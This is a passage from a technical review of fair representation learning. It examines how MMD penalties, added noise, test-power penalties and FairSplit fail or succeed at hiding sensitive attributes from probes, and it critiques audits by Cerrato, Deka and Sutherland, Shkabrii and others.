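Cerrato and colleagues give a different reason for doubt, which does not depend on kernels or samples. They measure leakage by mutual information, I(Z; A), the average reduction in uncertainty about the sensitive attribute a from knowing z. It is zero exactly when z and a are independent. Their theorem says that if every layer of a deterministic encoder is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, then

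I(Z; A) = I(X; A)

at every layer.

The proof is simple. If the encoder is one-to-one, each z comes from exactly one x, so P(a | z) = P(a | x). Seeing z therefore leaves the same uncertainty about a as seeing x, and the reduction in uncertainty is the same. (Cerrato and colleagues compare the entropies of x and z instead. That works for discrete inputs, but the entropy of a continuous variable changes when we merely rescale it.)

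The same reasoning applies to total variation, because each set of inputs corresponds to a set of representations with the same probability in each group. If the best possible probe on x has a balanced accuracy of 90%, the best possible probe on z does too, however small the MMD is.

For example, suppose x is 0 for everyone in one group and 1 for everyone in the other, and the encoder is z = wx. With σ = 1,

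MMD² = 2(1 − exp(−w²/2)).

The penalty falls smoothly to zero as w shrinks, and is only 0.0001 at w = 0.01. But if the groups are equal in size, the mutual information is exactly one bit for every w except 0, where it is zero. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the penalty without removing any information. Cerrato and colleagues note that with discrete inputs, mutual information can take only finitely many values, which makes it difficult to minimise directly by gradient descent.

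### When the theorem applies

The theorem is correct for one-to-one encoders, but Cerrato and colleagues apply it too widely. They assume only that the activation function, which each layer applies to its weighted sums, is one-to-one, as tanh and the sigmoid are. They say that different inputs always get different representations, even if z has fewer coordinates than x. This is false for continuous inputs, because different inputs can have the same weighted sums and therefore get the same representation.

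The encoder z = tanh(x₁ + x₂) gives the same value for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose x₁ − x₂ is 1 for everyone in the first group and −1 for everyone in the second, while x₁ + x₂ has the same distribution in both. Then z contains no information about group membership, even though x determines it. More generally, by a theorem in topology, no continuous function can map a solid region of d-dimensional space one-to-one into fewer than d dimensions. A continuous encoder that reduces the dimension of such inputs must therefore give some of them the same representation, but this need not remove the information about a.

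The claim is nearly right for discrete inputs. Two yes-or-no inputs with weights 0.3 and 0.5 have four possible sums, 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, so a single coordinate keeps all the information. Different inputs give the same sum only with special weights, such as two equal ones. Tables of categories and whole numbers are discrete, so the theorem is most relevant to the tabular datasets common in fairness research.

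Cerrato and colleagues also list several exceptions:

- ReLU, a common activation function, turns every negative number into zero, so it can merge many inputs.
- Computers store numbers with finite precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, the sigmoid returns exactly 1 for any input above about 17.
- An encoder can deliberately use few bits, or assign people to a small number of clusters.

Ordinary rounding errors offer little protection, since a 32-bit number has about seven significant digits and one is enough to encode group membership. Coarse rounding can work much better. On the row of alternating points, rounding every z down to a multiple of 2h merges each member of the first group with a neighbour from the second, which makes z independent of a. The rounding has to match the pattern, since rounding down to a multiple of h would change nothing.

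Even when the information is unchanged, it may become harder to extract. As an encoder moves the groups closer together, a probe with limited data may do worse on z than on x. Encryption with a fixed key is the extreme case. It is one-to-one, so the mutual information stays the same, but people without the key cannot use that information. The theorem therefore describes what an ideal probe could do. How well ordinary probes do is an empirical question, covered in the next section.

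### What added noise changes

The theorem does not cover encoders that add random noise to z, because the same z can then come from different inputs. On the row of alternating points, normally distributed noise reduces the best probe's balanced accuracy as follows.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Best probe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| h/4 | 95% |
| h/2 | 69% |
| h | 50.5% |

This noise has little effect on broad patterns. If the outcome depended on which half of a 2,000-point row a person was in, noise of size h would matter only for people near the middle.

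Noise also makes a small MMD more informative. Let p̃ and q̃ be the two groups' densities after adding normal noise with standard deviation σ/√2 to z. For a single coordinate,

MMD² = σ√(2π) ∫ (p̃(t) − q̃(t))² dt,

where MMD is calculated before adding the noise. If nearly all the noisy values lie in an interval of length L, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, up to a small error for the rest,

TV(p̃, q̃) ≤ ½ √(L × MMD² / (σ√(2π))).

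In the row with n = 1,000 and σ = h, the right-hand side is about 0.12, so no probe on the noisy values can have a balanced accuracy much above 56%. With noise of the right size, a small MMD therefore limits every classifier applied to the noisy values, although a probe on the original values could still be perfect.

This protection holds only if other people receive the noisy version of z and the encoder cannot make z so large that the noise becomes negligible. If an encoder multiplies its output by 100, noise of a fixed size becomes 100 times smaller relative to that output. Noise also doesn't hide differences much larger than itself, so the encoder still has to remove those.

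### The effect of many coordinates

The bound for noisy representations weakens quickly as the number of coordinates in z grows. With r coordinates, the factor L / (σ√(2π)) is raised to the rth power. If L is 10σ in every direction, the result is about 4 for one coordinate and about a million for ten. With ten coordinates, the bound limits the parity gap to 10 points only if squared MMD is below 4 × 10⁻⁸.

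MMD also becomes harder to distinguish from chance as dimensions are added. The error in estimating it has an upper limit that does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the MMD itself can shrink towards zero, so the same error matters more. Reddi and colleagues trace the common belief that kernel tests work well in high dimensions partly to confusing the estimation of MMD with a test of whether it is zero.

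The second mistake was to shift every coordinate by the same amount in some earlier simulations, which made the groups easier to distinguish with each added coordinate. For a fair comparison, Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups constant, which can be done by shifting only one coordinate. In their simulations, the power of the MMD test then fell as coordinates were added, at every bandwidth they tried.

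The next table gives exact values for two such cases. In the first, the groups' means differ by 1 on one coordinate. In the second, one coordinate has variance 1 in one group and 4 in the other. All other coordinates are standard normal in both groups, and σ = √r. The noise column gives the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate for two groups of 50 people drawn from the same distribution.

| Coordinates | Noise | MMD², different means | MMD², different variances |
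|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.177 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.0036 | 0.0002 |
| Best probe | | 69% | 66% |

The best possible probe does equally well in every row because it can ignore the irrelevant coordinates, which the MMD estimate cannot do. As the number of coordinates rises from one to a hundred, the difference in means falls from 11 times the noise to 1.7 times, at which point a test at the 5% level would miss it about half the time. Over the same range, the difference in variances falls from 6 times the noise to a tenth of it. Raising the penalty weight does not help because it multiplies the signal and the noise equally.

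Variance differences fade faster because distances between people become more alike as coordinates are added. With 100 coordinates of unit variance, most pairs of people are between 13 and 15 apart. Over that range, the RBF kernel is almost linear in squared distance, so the penalty compares little more than the group means, as it does with the very wide kernels described earlier.

*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes a similar failure in a test based on distance correlation, a relative of the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion. In high dimensions, the test has only trivial power to detect non-linear dependence between two vectors whose components are uncorrelated.

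Reddi and colleagues derive approximate formulas for particular families of distributions and say that the general question is not settled. It is also unknown how much the problem affects trained representations, since an encoder may spread group information over many coordinates, which makes it easier to detect with MMD. Real probes are also less effective in high dimensions, because they have to find the relevant coordinate from limited data. Larger samples help both MMD and probes. With 5,000 people per group and 100 coordinates, the noise in the MMD estimate falls to 0.00002, and even the difference in variances is about ten times larger.

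## How much demographic information is recovered after training?

Theory does not predict how much demographic information a trained encoder leaks, so researchers measure it with probes. In a large audit by Cerrato and colleagues, one MMD method came close to hiding the sensitive attribute at high penalty weights. With another, probes still predicted the attribute well above chance at many or all weights. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the probes were.

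### How to run an audit

A sound audit has five steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and encode people who played no part in its training.
2. Train probes from several families on some of these people, for example logistic regression, boosted decision trees, nearest neighbours and neural networks.
3. Tune each probe on a second set of people and choose the best one.
4. Report the balanced accuracy or AUC of the chosen probe on a third set, with a margin of error.
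5. Repeat everything, including the training of the encoder, with several random seeds.

The probe needs to be trained on people the encoder was not trained on, because the encoder may remove demographic differences only among the people in its own training data. A probe trained on those same people would then have no differences to learn from.

Choosing the best probe on the test data would overstate leakage. If the test set is roughly a third of German Credit, with 100 people from one group and 230 from the other, the balanced accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The best of ten such probes with independent errors would score about 55% on average, rather than 50%.

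It also helps to run the same probes on the raw inputs x. If the encoder uses only x, no probe on z can beat the best possible probe on x. A score of 60% on z means the encoder removed very little if the score on x was 62%, and a lot if it was 90%.

A weak probe can understate how much demographic information an encoder leaves in its representation z. Suppose z is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. Logistic regression on z can't separate the groups because their means are equal, so its AUC is 50%. If the probe can also use z², its balanced accuracy reaches 66%. Linear models can also miss demographic information in real data. Cerrato and colleagues chose census data from Alaska and Hawaii for their audit because an automated search predicted race from the inputs much better than a linear model did.

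### Detectable differences can be small

A two-sample test, such as the MMD permutation test, combines evidence from everyone in the sample, while a probe classifies one person at a time. The test can therefore detect differences between groups that barely improve a probe's accuracy.

Suppose z is normally distributed in each of two groups, with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.05 apart. At σ = 1, the squared MMD between the groups is 0.0005. With 20,000 people per group, this is about 13 times the standard deviation that the unbiased estimate would have if the groups were identical, so an MMD test would almost certainly detect the difference. But the best possible probe has a balanced accuracy of 51%, and no classifier on z can have a parity gap above 2 percentage points.

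A test result therefore needs a probe score to show how large the leakage is, and the probe score needs a margin of error. With 20,000 test people per group, a probe score of 51% is four standard errors above chance, which is good evidence of a small leak. The same score on the German Credit test set above would not be evidence of a leak.

### An audit of eight methods

Cerrato and colleagues audited eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a Portuguese bank's marketing records, and the census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They trained with the loss

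(1 − γ) × (prediction loss) + γ × (fairness penalty),

which is equivalent to a penalty weight of λ = γ/(1 − γ). For each method and dataset, they did the following 15 times:

1. Put two thirds of the people in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Try 100 combinations of settings with threefold cross-validation, and keep the one that best predicts y without a penalty.
3. Retrain the model with those settings at γ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
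4. Extract the representation from the second-to-last layer of each model.
5. Run an automated search for the best probe on the training people's representations, and score it on the test people's.

The search over settings takes 8 × 6 × 15 × 100 × 3 = 216,000 model fits. Retraining adds 7,920, for a total of 223,920, close to the roughly 225,000 that Cerrato and colleagues report. They also report 110,000 automated probe fits. Since there were 7,920 representations to probe, this figure probably counts individual candidates, about 14 per representation.

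The table shows how well the probes did as γ increased.

| Method | How it removes the attribute | Noise or coarse rounding in z | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational fair autoencoder | MMD penalty and a prior | Noise | Near chance at high γ |
| ICVAE, another variational autoencoder | Penalty on mutual information | Noise | Near chance at high γ |
| BinaryMI | Penalty on mutual information | Both | Near chance at high γ |
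| DetBinaryMI | Same as BinaryMI | Rounding | Near chance at high γ |
| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD penalty | Neither | Well above chance at many or all γ |
| DebiasClassifier | Adversarial network | Neither | Well above chance at many or all γ |
| NVP | Moves the attribute into one coordinate, then sets it to zero | Neither | Well above chance at many or all γ |
| Prototype method of Zemel and colleagues | Matches group averages | Neither, in the software used | Well above chance at many or all γ |

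Cerrato and colleagues present these scores only as curves, so the summary above is qualitative. The results at γ = 1 deserve little weight because the prediction loss disappears there.

Two features of the design particularly affect the MMD results. The probes were trained on the same people as the encoders, so they may have missed leakage that the encoders suppressed in the training data but not in new data. The near-chance scores are therefore less reliable than the high ones. The search over settings also ran without a penalty (γ = 0), so the kernel bandwidth had no effect and the search could not have found a good value for it. A better bandwidth might have reduced the leakage from Deep Domain Confusion.

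### Does noise explain the difference?

Cerrato and colleagues expected this pattern from their theorem that a one-to-one encoder without noise keeps all the information about the sensitive attribute. They think the variational fair autoencoder can remove information because it adds noise to z, while Deep Domain Confusion adds no noise and so cannot.

The autoencoder's prior and decoder discourage z from carrying the attribute even without the MMD term, whereas Deep Domain Confusion is an ordinary classifier with an MMD penalty on one of its layers.

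The kernels may differ as well. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) developed the method in *Deep Domain Confusion* to recognise office objects in photographs from a new source, such as a webcam. They compute MMD as the distance between the average features, which is equivalent to using a linear kernel and ignores differences in spread or shape. Cerrato and colleagues do not give the kernel or bandwidth they used for either method, so their comparison may reflect not only the effect of noise but also the difference between a Gaussian kernel and a comparison of means.

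Other results in the audit weaken the noise explanation. DetBinaryMI, which removes BinaryMI's random sampling but keeps its coarse rounding, also had probe scores close to chance, so noise is not necessary if z is coarse enough. Cerrato and colleagues also tested a version of DebiasClassifier with ReLU activations, to which the theorem does not apply. It did not consistently remove the attribute either, and its probe scores stayed about the same at every γ, so falling outside the theorem does not guarantee removal.

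It is also unclear how much the MMD penalty contributed to the autoencoder's result. ICVAE came close to chance without MMD. In an earlier experiment on COMPAS, *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2022) varied the weight of the autoencoder's MMD term. It measured fairness by comparing how often the model ranked a positive case from each group above a negative case from the other. The weight had a correlation of −0.168 with fairness and 0.173 with AUC. Both correlations are weak, and a working penalty should produce the opposite signs. For one of the paper's own methods, the corresponding correlations were 0.924 and −0.836. The autoencoder's decisions were mostly fair at all weights but not very accurate, which suggests that much of the fairness came from the rest of the model.

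Researchers could isolate the effect of the noise by training the same encoder with the same kernel, with and without noise, and probing both versions. For the autoencoder, they would also need to probe the means of the bell curves separately from the random draws. Cerrato and colleagues do not specify whether their probes received the means or the draws.

### Noise against stronger probes

Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *FairNVT*, tested how well noise prevents several probes from recovering the sensitive attribute. They trained two small add-ons to a frozen image model, one producing a task embedding and the other an embedding of the sensitive attribute. They capped the norm of the sensitive embedding at C, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5C to each coordinate, concatenated the result with the task embedding, and fed the combined representation to a classifier.

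The loss used by Tang and colleagues includes the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion between the task embedding and the attribute, with a Gaussian kernel. For two groups, this is a multiple of squared MMD. They always add or remove it together with a term that pushes the two embeddings towards being orthogonal, so they don't test an MMD penalty on its own.

The table gives the balanced accuracy of their probes, small neural networks, on photographs from CelebA. The model predicted smiling in one task, with gender as the demographic attribute, and a big nose in the other, with age as the attribute.

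| What the probe received | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive embedding without noise | 99.0% | 80.1% |
| Sensitive embedding with noise | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Task embedding | 68.6% | 60.4% |
| Combined representation | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| Combined, probe with 10 hidden layers | 51.1% | 53.6% |
| Combined, noise averaged over 5 draws | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Combined, noise averaged over 50 draws | 92.3% | 76.3% |

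Tang and colleagues conclude that the combined representation hides the attribute well, even from deeper probes. Their own table contradicts this. The combined representation contains the whole task embedding, so a probe that ignored the noisy coordinates would identify gender with 68.6% balanced accuracy. The probes scored lower because they failed to find the useful coordinates among hundreds of noisy ones, and adding layers did not fix this. A score of 68.6% implies that some classifier has a parity gap of 37 points. (The text gives the accuracy on the task embedding as about 80%, so the leakage may be larger.)

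The probes also missed information in the noisy part. Two embeddings of length C can be at most 2C apart, so with noise of 5C, balanced accuracy from one draw can be at most Φ(0.2), or 58%. Averaging 50 draws shrinks the noise by a factor of √50 and raises this limit to 92%. The gender probe reached about that level with 50 draws, which suggests that men and women were nearly as far apart as the length limit allows. A probe should then be able to reach close to 58% from one draw, but the gender probe scored 50.2%.

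Anyone who can encode the same person repeatedly can average away the noise. The variational fair autoencoder has the same weakness, since the average of many draws approaches the mean of the bell curve that the encoder assigns to that person. Releasing a single draw for each person prevents this, but only if the encoder stays private.

### Fair decisions from a leaky representation

In the audit by Cerrato and colleagues, most methods made similarly accurate and fair decisions, and the decisions generally became fairer as γ rose. They measured fairness by averaging the parity gap over 100 cut-offs. On COMPAS, DebiasClassifier had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness of all eight methods, yet its representation still leaked information about race, which an audit of its decisions alone would have missed.

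Their explanation is that when the attribute is correlated with the outcome, a classifier that predicts poorly is also relatively fair. For example, if the bank in the first section replaced a random half of its classifier's decisions with coin flips, the true positive rate would fall from 80% to 65% and the false positive rate would rise from 20% to 35%. The parity gap would halve, from 12 points to 6, but z would contain as much information about age as before.

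This can happen even when the classifier isn't weak. Tang and colleagues also trained their model without noise, with and without a penalty on the parity gap of its predictions. The penalty reduced the gap from 14.1 points to 8.6, while accuracy barely changed, from 93.1% to 92.7%. A probe predicted gender with 98.9% accuracy in both cases, so the classifier had learned to use the gender information less, but the information was still there.

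Deepfake detectors, which identify AI-manipulated images, are an even clearer example. In *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called IIL to make similar errors across six groups defined by gender and skin tone. They then trained a linear probe on 4,713 face images, balanced across the groups, to predict each face's group from the features of four detectors. In the table, the equalized odds gap is the largest difference between any two groups in true or false positive rates.

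| Detector | Equalized odds gap | Probe accuracy, six groups | Probe accuracy, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 17.6 points | 55.1% | 71.7% |
| DAG-FDD | 12.2 points | 37.7% | 61.5% |
| PG-FDD | 9.6 points | 22.1% | 54.4% |
| IIL | 1.5 points | 41.1% | 66.3% |
| Always guessing the largest group | – | 17.0% | 50.7% |

IIL had by far the fairest decisions and the highest AUC, 99.4%, but its features revealed more about group membership than those of two less fair detectors. Equalized odds allows some leakage when the share of fakes differs between groups. However, the share of images IIL flagged differed by at most 14 points between any two groups, and IIL was 98.6% accurate. If the probe's sample had similar shares of fakes, the leakage that equalized odds allows could explain a gender score of at most about 58%.

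None of the four detectors is described as using an MMD penalty. IIL constrains the classifier's errors, and Ezeakunne and colleagues suggest matching feature distributions as future work. The results therefore don't test the penalty, but they are evidence that a small gap in error rates does not rule out demographic information in the features. The linear probe used only 50 combinations of the original features, so a stronger probe might find more of this information.

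### Reuse on unseen tasks

A representation meant for other people to use should work on tasks the encoder was not trained for. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) criticise the common practice of evaluating encoders only on their training task, because it rewards encoders that keep only the information needed for that task.

In *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning*, Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020) trained one encoder on many tasks at once and tested it on a new one. They compared three penalties: the difference between group means, MMD with a Gaussian kernel, and the Sinkhorn divergence, which is related to the distance used in FairCLIP. The sensitive attribute was gender, and the tasks were to predict exam scores at 139 London schools, grades in ten exams at the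 University of Genoa, and film ratings.

They left out one task at random, trained the encoder on the rest and froze it. They then trained a linear classifier for the missing task on 70% of its data, with no fairness penalty, and tested it on the other 30%. The next table gives the error in percent, followed by the parity gap in points, averaged over 30 repetitions. Because some tasks have more than two possible outputs, the gap is the average difference in how often men and women receive each output. These results are for a non-linear encoder that did not receive gender as an input.

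| New task | No penalty | Means only | MMD | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School exams | 7.7 / 8.8 | 9.9 / 1.8 | 10.1 / 1.7 | 10.2 / 1.7 |
| University exams | 9.1 / 17.5 | 11.7 / 13.6 | 11.9 / 12.6 | 11.6 / 11.5 |
| Film ratings | 7.9 / 12.8 | 10.3 / 1.2 | 10.1 / 0.9 | 9.8 / 0.8 |

On new tasks, the MMD penalty reduced the gap by 81% for schools and 93% for films, but raised error by 2 to 3 points. For university exams, it reduced the gap by only 28%. The penalty was also less effective on new tasks than on the training tasks, where the gaps with MMD were 0.7 points for schools, 7.2 for university exams and 0.2 for films.

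Matching the means worked almost as well as MMD. This is unsurprising, because the new classifiers were linear, as in the age experiment of Zemel and colleagues. The results show little about what a non-linear classifier could do with the same representation. Oneto and colleagues did not train probes to predict gender, so it is unknown how much information about gender remained in the representation.

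They also proved a bound for new tasks. If the training tasks are a random sample of all tasks, then with high probability the average squared MMD on a new task exceeds the average estimate on the training tasks by at most a constant times √(r/T), plus a term that shrinks as 1/√T, where r is the number of coordinates in z and T is the number of training tasks. The university data had only nine training tasks, so even with two coordinates √(r/T) is 0.47, which is too large for the bound to be useful. Having too few tasks may partly explain the poor university result, but it cannot fully explain it, because with a linear encoder and the same number of tasks, the MMD penalty reduced the university gap from 7.5 points to 1.1, although the error was higher, at 16.5%.

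## Do stronger kernel tests and other distances remove more?

Encoders trained with an MMD penalty often leak demographic information, so researchers have tried penalising other quantities, such as the power of a kernel test, an adversary's success or a different distance. Others project the information out or restrict what the encoder can output. Restricting the encoder gives the strongest guarantee. The experiments do not establish that changing the distance removes more of the information a non-linear probe can find.

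### Minimising the power of a test

Deka and Sutherland train the encoder so that a two-sample test cannot distinguish the groups. Their penalty is the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference using m people from each group. For large m, the power of the ordinary MMD test is about

Φ((MMD² − c/m) / √V_m),

where V_m is the variance of the unbiased estimate and c/m is the threshold that the estimate must exceed.

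Earlier researchers used this formula to find kernels with high power by maximising MMD²/√V_m. They ignored c, which matters little when the power is already high. This shortcut fails when the goal is low power, because without c the formula gives a power of Φ(0) = 50% for identical groups, whereas a test at the 5% level should find a difference only 5% of the time.

The ratio also makes it hard to balance two goals. Deka and Sutherland want the test to have low power between demographic groups but high power between people with different outcomes, so that z stays useful. If the loss used the ratio for both, raising the outcome ratio from 5 to 6 would count as much as lowering the demographic ratio from 1 to 0, although only the second change affects the power much.

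Shuffling the group labels gives an estimate of the threshold c, but it takes perhaps a hundred times as many matrix-vector multiplications as estimating the MMD. The threshold and the MMD were also estimated from the same batch, and they were so strongly related that training rarely reduced the estimated power below about 50%. Splitting the batch helped, but left half as much data for each estimate.

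A block test has a simpler threshold:

1. Divide the sample into b blocks, each with B people from each group.
2. Compute the unbiased estimate of squared MMD in each block and average the results.
3. Treat this average as normally distributed with mean MMD² and variance V_B/b, by the central limit theorem. V_B is the variance of the estimate from one block.
4. Conclude that the groups differ if the average exceeds t√(V_B/b), where t = 1.645 for a test at the 5% level.

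Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the condition in step 4 into a standard normal variable exceeding t − √b MMD²/√V_B. The power is therefore

Φ(√b MMD²/√V_B − t).

At the 5% level, the block test rejects 5% of the time when the groups are identical. With 45 blocks, it rejects 17% of the time when MMD²/√V_B is 0.1, 51% when the ratio is 0.25 and 96% when it is 0.5.

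Deka and Sutherland estimate the ratio from an ordinary batch and put it into the formula, with b and B both equal to √m, without ever running the block test. The variance depends on sample size in a known way, so a batch of 32 can give a rough estimate of the power of a test with 2,000 people. However, block tests are less powerful than ordinary MMD tests on the same data, so a low value of this penalty does not mean that the ordinary test would fail to detect a difference.

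Dividing by the standard deviation also narrows the rescaling loophole. If the groups differ in their means and z is already small, shrinking z further reduces squared MMD and its standard deviation in the same proportion, which leaves the power unchanged. (The variance estimate includes an added constant, so this stops working once the variance is much smaller than that constant.)

The method has drawbacks too. Deka and Sutherland prove that the ratio has no unbiased estimator, so the earlier argument that batch gradients of squared MMD are correct on average does not apply to it. The power curve is also flat near 100%, which leaves almost no gradient to bring widely separated groups together. With 45 blocks and a ratio of 1, for example, the power is already 99.99998%.

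### Why the method uses several bandwidths

To cover several scales at once, Deka and Sutherland compute the power for a grid of Gaussian kernels and penalise the highest value:

L = λ × (highest power between groups) − (highest power between outcomes) + (prediction loss).

Taking the maximum power over a grid of bandwidths is better than summing squared MMDs, where one bandwidth can dominate the sum. Power has the same range at every bandwidth, so the maximum selects the kernel that detects the difference best. A grid can still miss patterns outside its range. Training a new kernel in alternation with the encoder would cover more patterns, but Deka and Sutherland found the grid sufficient in their experiments.

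They tested a marginal version and a class-conditional version. The marginal version doesn't need both group and outcome labels for the same person, so a bank could take each label from a separate dataset. But it works poorly when group and outcome are strongly correlated, because the pair of distributions it is meant to merge then resembles the pair it is meant to separate.

### What MMD-B-Fair achieved

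Deka and Sutherland used seven values of λ from 0 to 10,000 and averaged ten runs at each. They tested the method on three datasets, with gender as the demographic attribute in Adult, race in COMPAS and age in Heritage Health. On Heritage Health, the model predicted the Charlson index, an estimate of a patient's risk of dying within ten years.

The probes were small neural networks. For both versions of the method, their accuracy fell to the largest group's share of the data, which was 50% on Adult, 66% on COMPAS and 76% on Heritage Health. Because plain accuracy can hide leakage when the groups differ in size, the COMPAS and Heritage Health results are weak evidence of removal.

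On Adult, the groups were equal in size. Income depended strongly on gender in the training data (chi-squared statistic of 1,178) but not in the test data (0.0), where men and women had the same base rate of high income. Deka and Sutherland describe this as a shift between the two sets. A random split of Adult would almost never produce it, so the test set was probably selected to be balanced.

This makes the representation look more private than it would be on ordinary Adult data, where the base rates differ by about 20 points. A probe given only a perfect prediction of income could reach 60% balanced accuracy on that data, but would score 50% on this test set.

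Deka and Sutherland also ran an MMD test with a kernel trained to distinguish the groups in the finished representations. They repeated it on 64 samples at a time and found it far more sensitive to leakage than the probes. The differences that such a small test detects may be large enough to matter. With 64 people from each group and two bell curves of equal spread, the means must be 0.29 standard deviations apart for even the best test at the 5% level to detect the difference half the time. At that distance, some classifier would have a parity gap of 12 points.

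### New tasks reveal leakage

Deka and Sutherland then used the Heritage Health representations to train new classifiers, without a fairness penalty, to predict five groups of medical conditions that the encoder had not trained on. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the parity gap between age groups in points. The sigmoid distance is the parametric method described below, and FCRL limits mutual information.

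| Condition code | FCRL | Sigmoid distance | MMD-B-Fair, marginal | MMD-B-Fair, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSC2a3 | 58.0 / 0.8 | 72.8 / 30.7 | 71.3 / 27.8 | 70.3 / 15.5 |
| METAB3 | 53.9 / 2.3 | 72.4 / 45.5 | 70.7 / 34.4 | 69.4 / 17.9 |
| ARTHSPIN | 59.3 / 2.0 | 70.6 / 25.4 | 67.5 / 17.0 | 67.8 / 12.3 |
| NEUMENT | 60.1 / 0.9 | 68.0 / 27.1 | 67.1 / 13.2 | 67.3 / 5.5 |
| MISCHRT | 69.3 / 1.4 | 73.5 / 15.0 | 73.0 / 12.8 | 72.5 / 3.6 |

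The conditional version had the best balance between accuracy and fairness. It also had smaller parity gaps than the marginal version, although only the marginal version aims for parity. The strong correlation between age and the Charlson index probably explains this.

The gaps are also evidence of leakage. A parity gap of 34.4 points on METAB3 means that the new classifier, used as a probe for age, has a balanced accuracy of at least 67%. Its plain accuracy could still be below the 76% majority share. For example, if it labelled 60% of the smaller group and 26% of the larger one as "smaller group", it would be right for only 71% of patients. The conditional version's gap of 17.9 points still implies a balanced accuracy of 59%.

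The table omits two adversarial methods because each has the same parity gap on all five tasks, 47.7 points for one and 34.9 for the other. Five different classifiers should not have identical gaps, so these figures are probably errors.

In an experiment on Adult, Deka and Sutherland changed the loss one term at a time. Removing the prediction loss made classifiers trained on z inaccurate. Removing the term for power between outcomes preserved accuracy but made fairness slightly worse at high accuracies. When they kept the prediction loss but replaced the demographic power with MMD divided by its standard deviation, the representation became perfectly fair, but predictions of income fell to chance.

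That collapse may come partly from the size of the penalty, since power cannot exceed 1 but the ratio has no upper limit. Their experiments lack an ordinary squared-MMD penalty with a tuned weight, so they do not show that minimising power works better.

### FairSplit and its probes

Shkabrii and colleagues later tested MMD-B-Fair against FairSplit, which divides the coordinates of z between a part for prediction and a part for sensitive information. For each coordinate, let V_y be the variation among people with the same outcome and V_a the variation among people in the same group. The score

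V_a / (V_y + V_a)

is high when the coordinate follows the outcome more closely than the group. If a running average of the score exceeds 0.5, the classifier uses the coordinate. Alongside the HSIC penalty described earlier, the loss rewards HSIC between the group and the part that the classifier does not use.

The split did reduce the parity gap in decisions. On the CelebA task from the bandwidth sweep, the gap was 18.3 points with the full method and 26.6 with an HSIC penalty on the whole representation, at similar average precision.

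Shkabrii and colleagues then trained two probes, a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, on the input to each method's classifier. The two Adult columns in their results are for these probes, and chance is 50% for both. The fourth column below converts the neural probe's balanced accuracy b into 2b − 1, a parity gap that some classifier on z could reach. The last column is the parity gap of the method's own classifier.

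| Method | Linear probe | Neural probe | Reachable gap | Own classifier's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71.7% | 79.1% | 58 points | 19.4 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 80.0% | 80.1% | 60 points | 6.1 points |
| HSIC on predictions | 72.0% | 78.6% | 57 points | 1.9 points |
| MMD-B-Fair | 68.9% | 79.3% | 59 points | 3.7 points |
| FairSplit | 60.5% | 78.5% | 57 points | 1.0 points |

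None of these methods hid gender from the neural probe. MMD-B-Fair scored about the same as no penalty, and FairSplit was only 0.6 points better. The methods' own classifiers made decisions that were nearly at parity, but someone else could train a very unequal classifier on the same representations.

FairSplit's results on images were similar. In frozen features from CLIP, the image and text model, a linear probe recovered gender from the prediction part with 50% to 64% balanced accuracy, but a neural probe reached 89% to 97%. Shkabrii and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem bounds the difference in average scores only for linear classifiers.

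The bandwidth may explain why the linear information fell but the rest stayed. FairSplit multiplies σ² by the number of coordinates, so σ = 2 with 64 coordinates on Adult is a bandwidth of 16 in this report's notation, and σ = 5 with 512 coordinates on CelebA is a bandwidth of 113. (The FairSplit values in the earlier bandwidth sweep need the same conversion.) If each coordinate had unit variance, two people's representations on CelebA would typically be 32 apart, and a kernel with a bandwidth of 113 would compare little more than means.

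### Why the two sets of probes disagree

The two papers used MMD-B-Fair on Adult under very different conditions.

| | Deka and Sutherland | Shkabrii and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Test set with equal groups and equal base rates | 67.5% men, base rates 19.8 points apart |
| Encoder layers | 256, 128, 64, 32, 16 | 512, 256, 64 |
| Training | Up to 100 passes through the data, batches of 64 | 150 steps with batches of 1,024, penalty only after step 50 |
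| Penalty weight | 0 to 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Neural probe's result | 50% accuracy | 79.3% balanced accuracy |

The penalty weight probably explains much of this result. Among settings that kept at least 95% of the unpenalised model's average precision on validation data, Shkabrii and colleagues chose the one with the smallest parity gap. This rule favours fair decisions with little loss of average precision, even if the representation still contains gender information. Power is at most 1, so at a weight of 0.5 the penalty could add at most 0.5 to the loss, and it was applied for only 100 steps.

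Their encoder also kept four times as many coordinates, so it could hold more information about gender. They adapted the original code to a shared benchmark, which may have introduced other differences. Deka and Sutherland's balanced test set removes any leakage that comes through income.

The two results are therefore compatible. A heavy penalty may hide gender from a probe on that test set, while a light one leaves it detectable on ordinary data. A fair comparison would probe one encoder at every penalty weight, on an ordinary split, and report the probe's balanced accuracy alongside the loss in task accuracy. Without such a test, the 79.3% is better evidence of what a user would get after tuning for accurate and fair decisions.

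### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alternates between improving the adversary, the network that predicts the group from z, and updating the encoder to minimise

L = (prediction loss) − λ × (adversary's loss).

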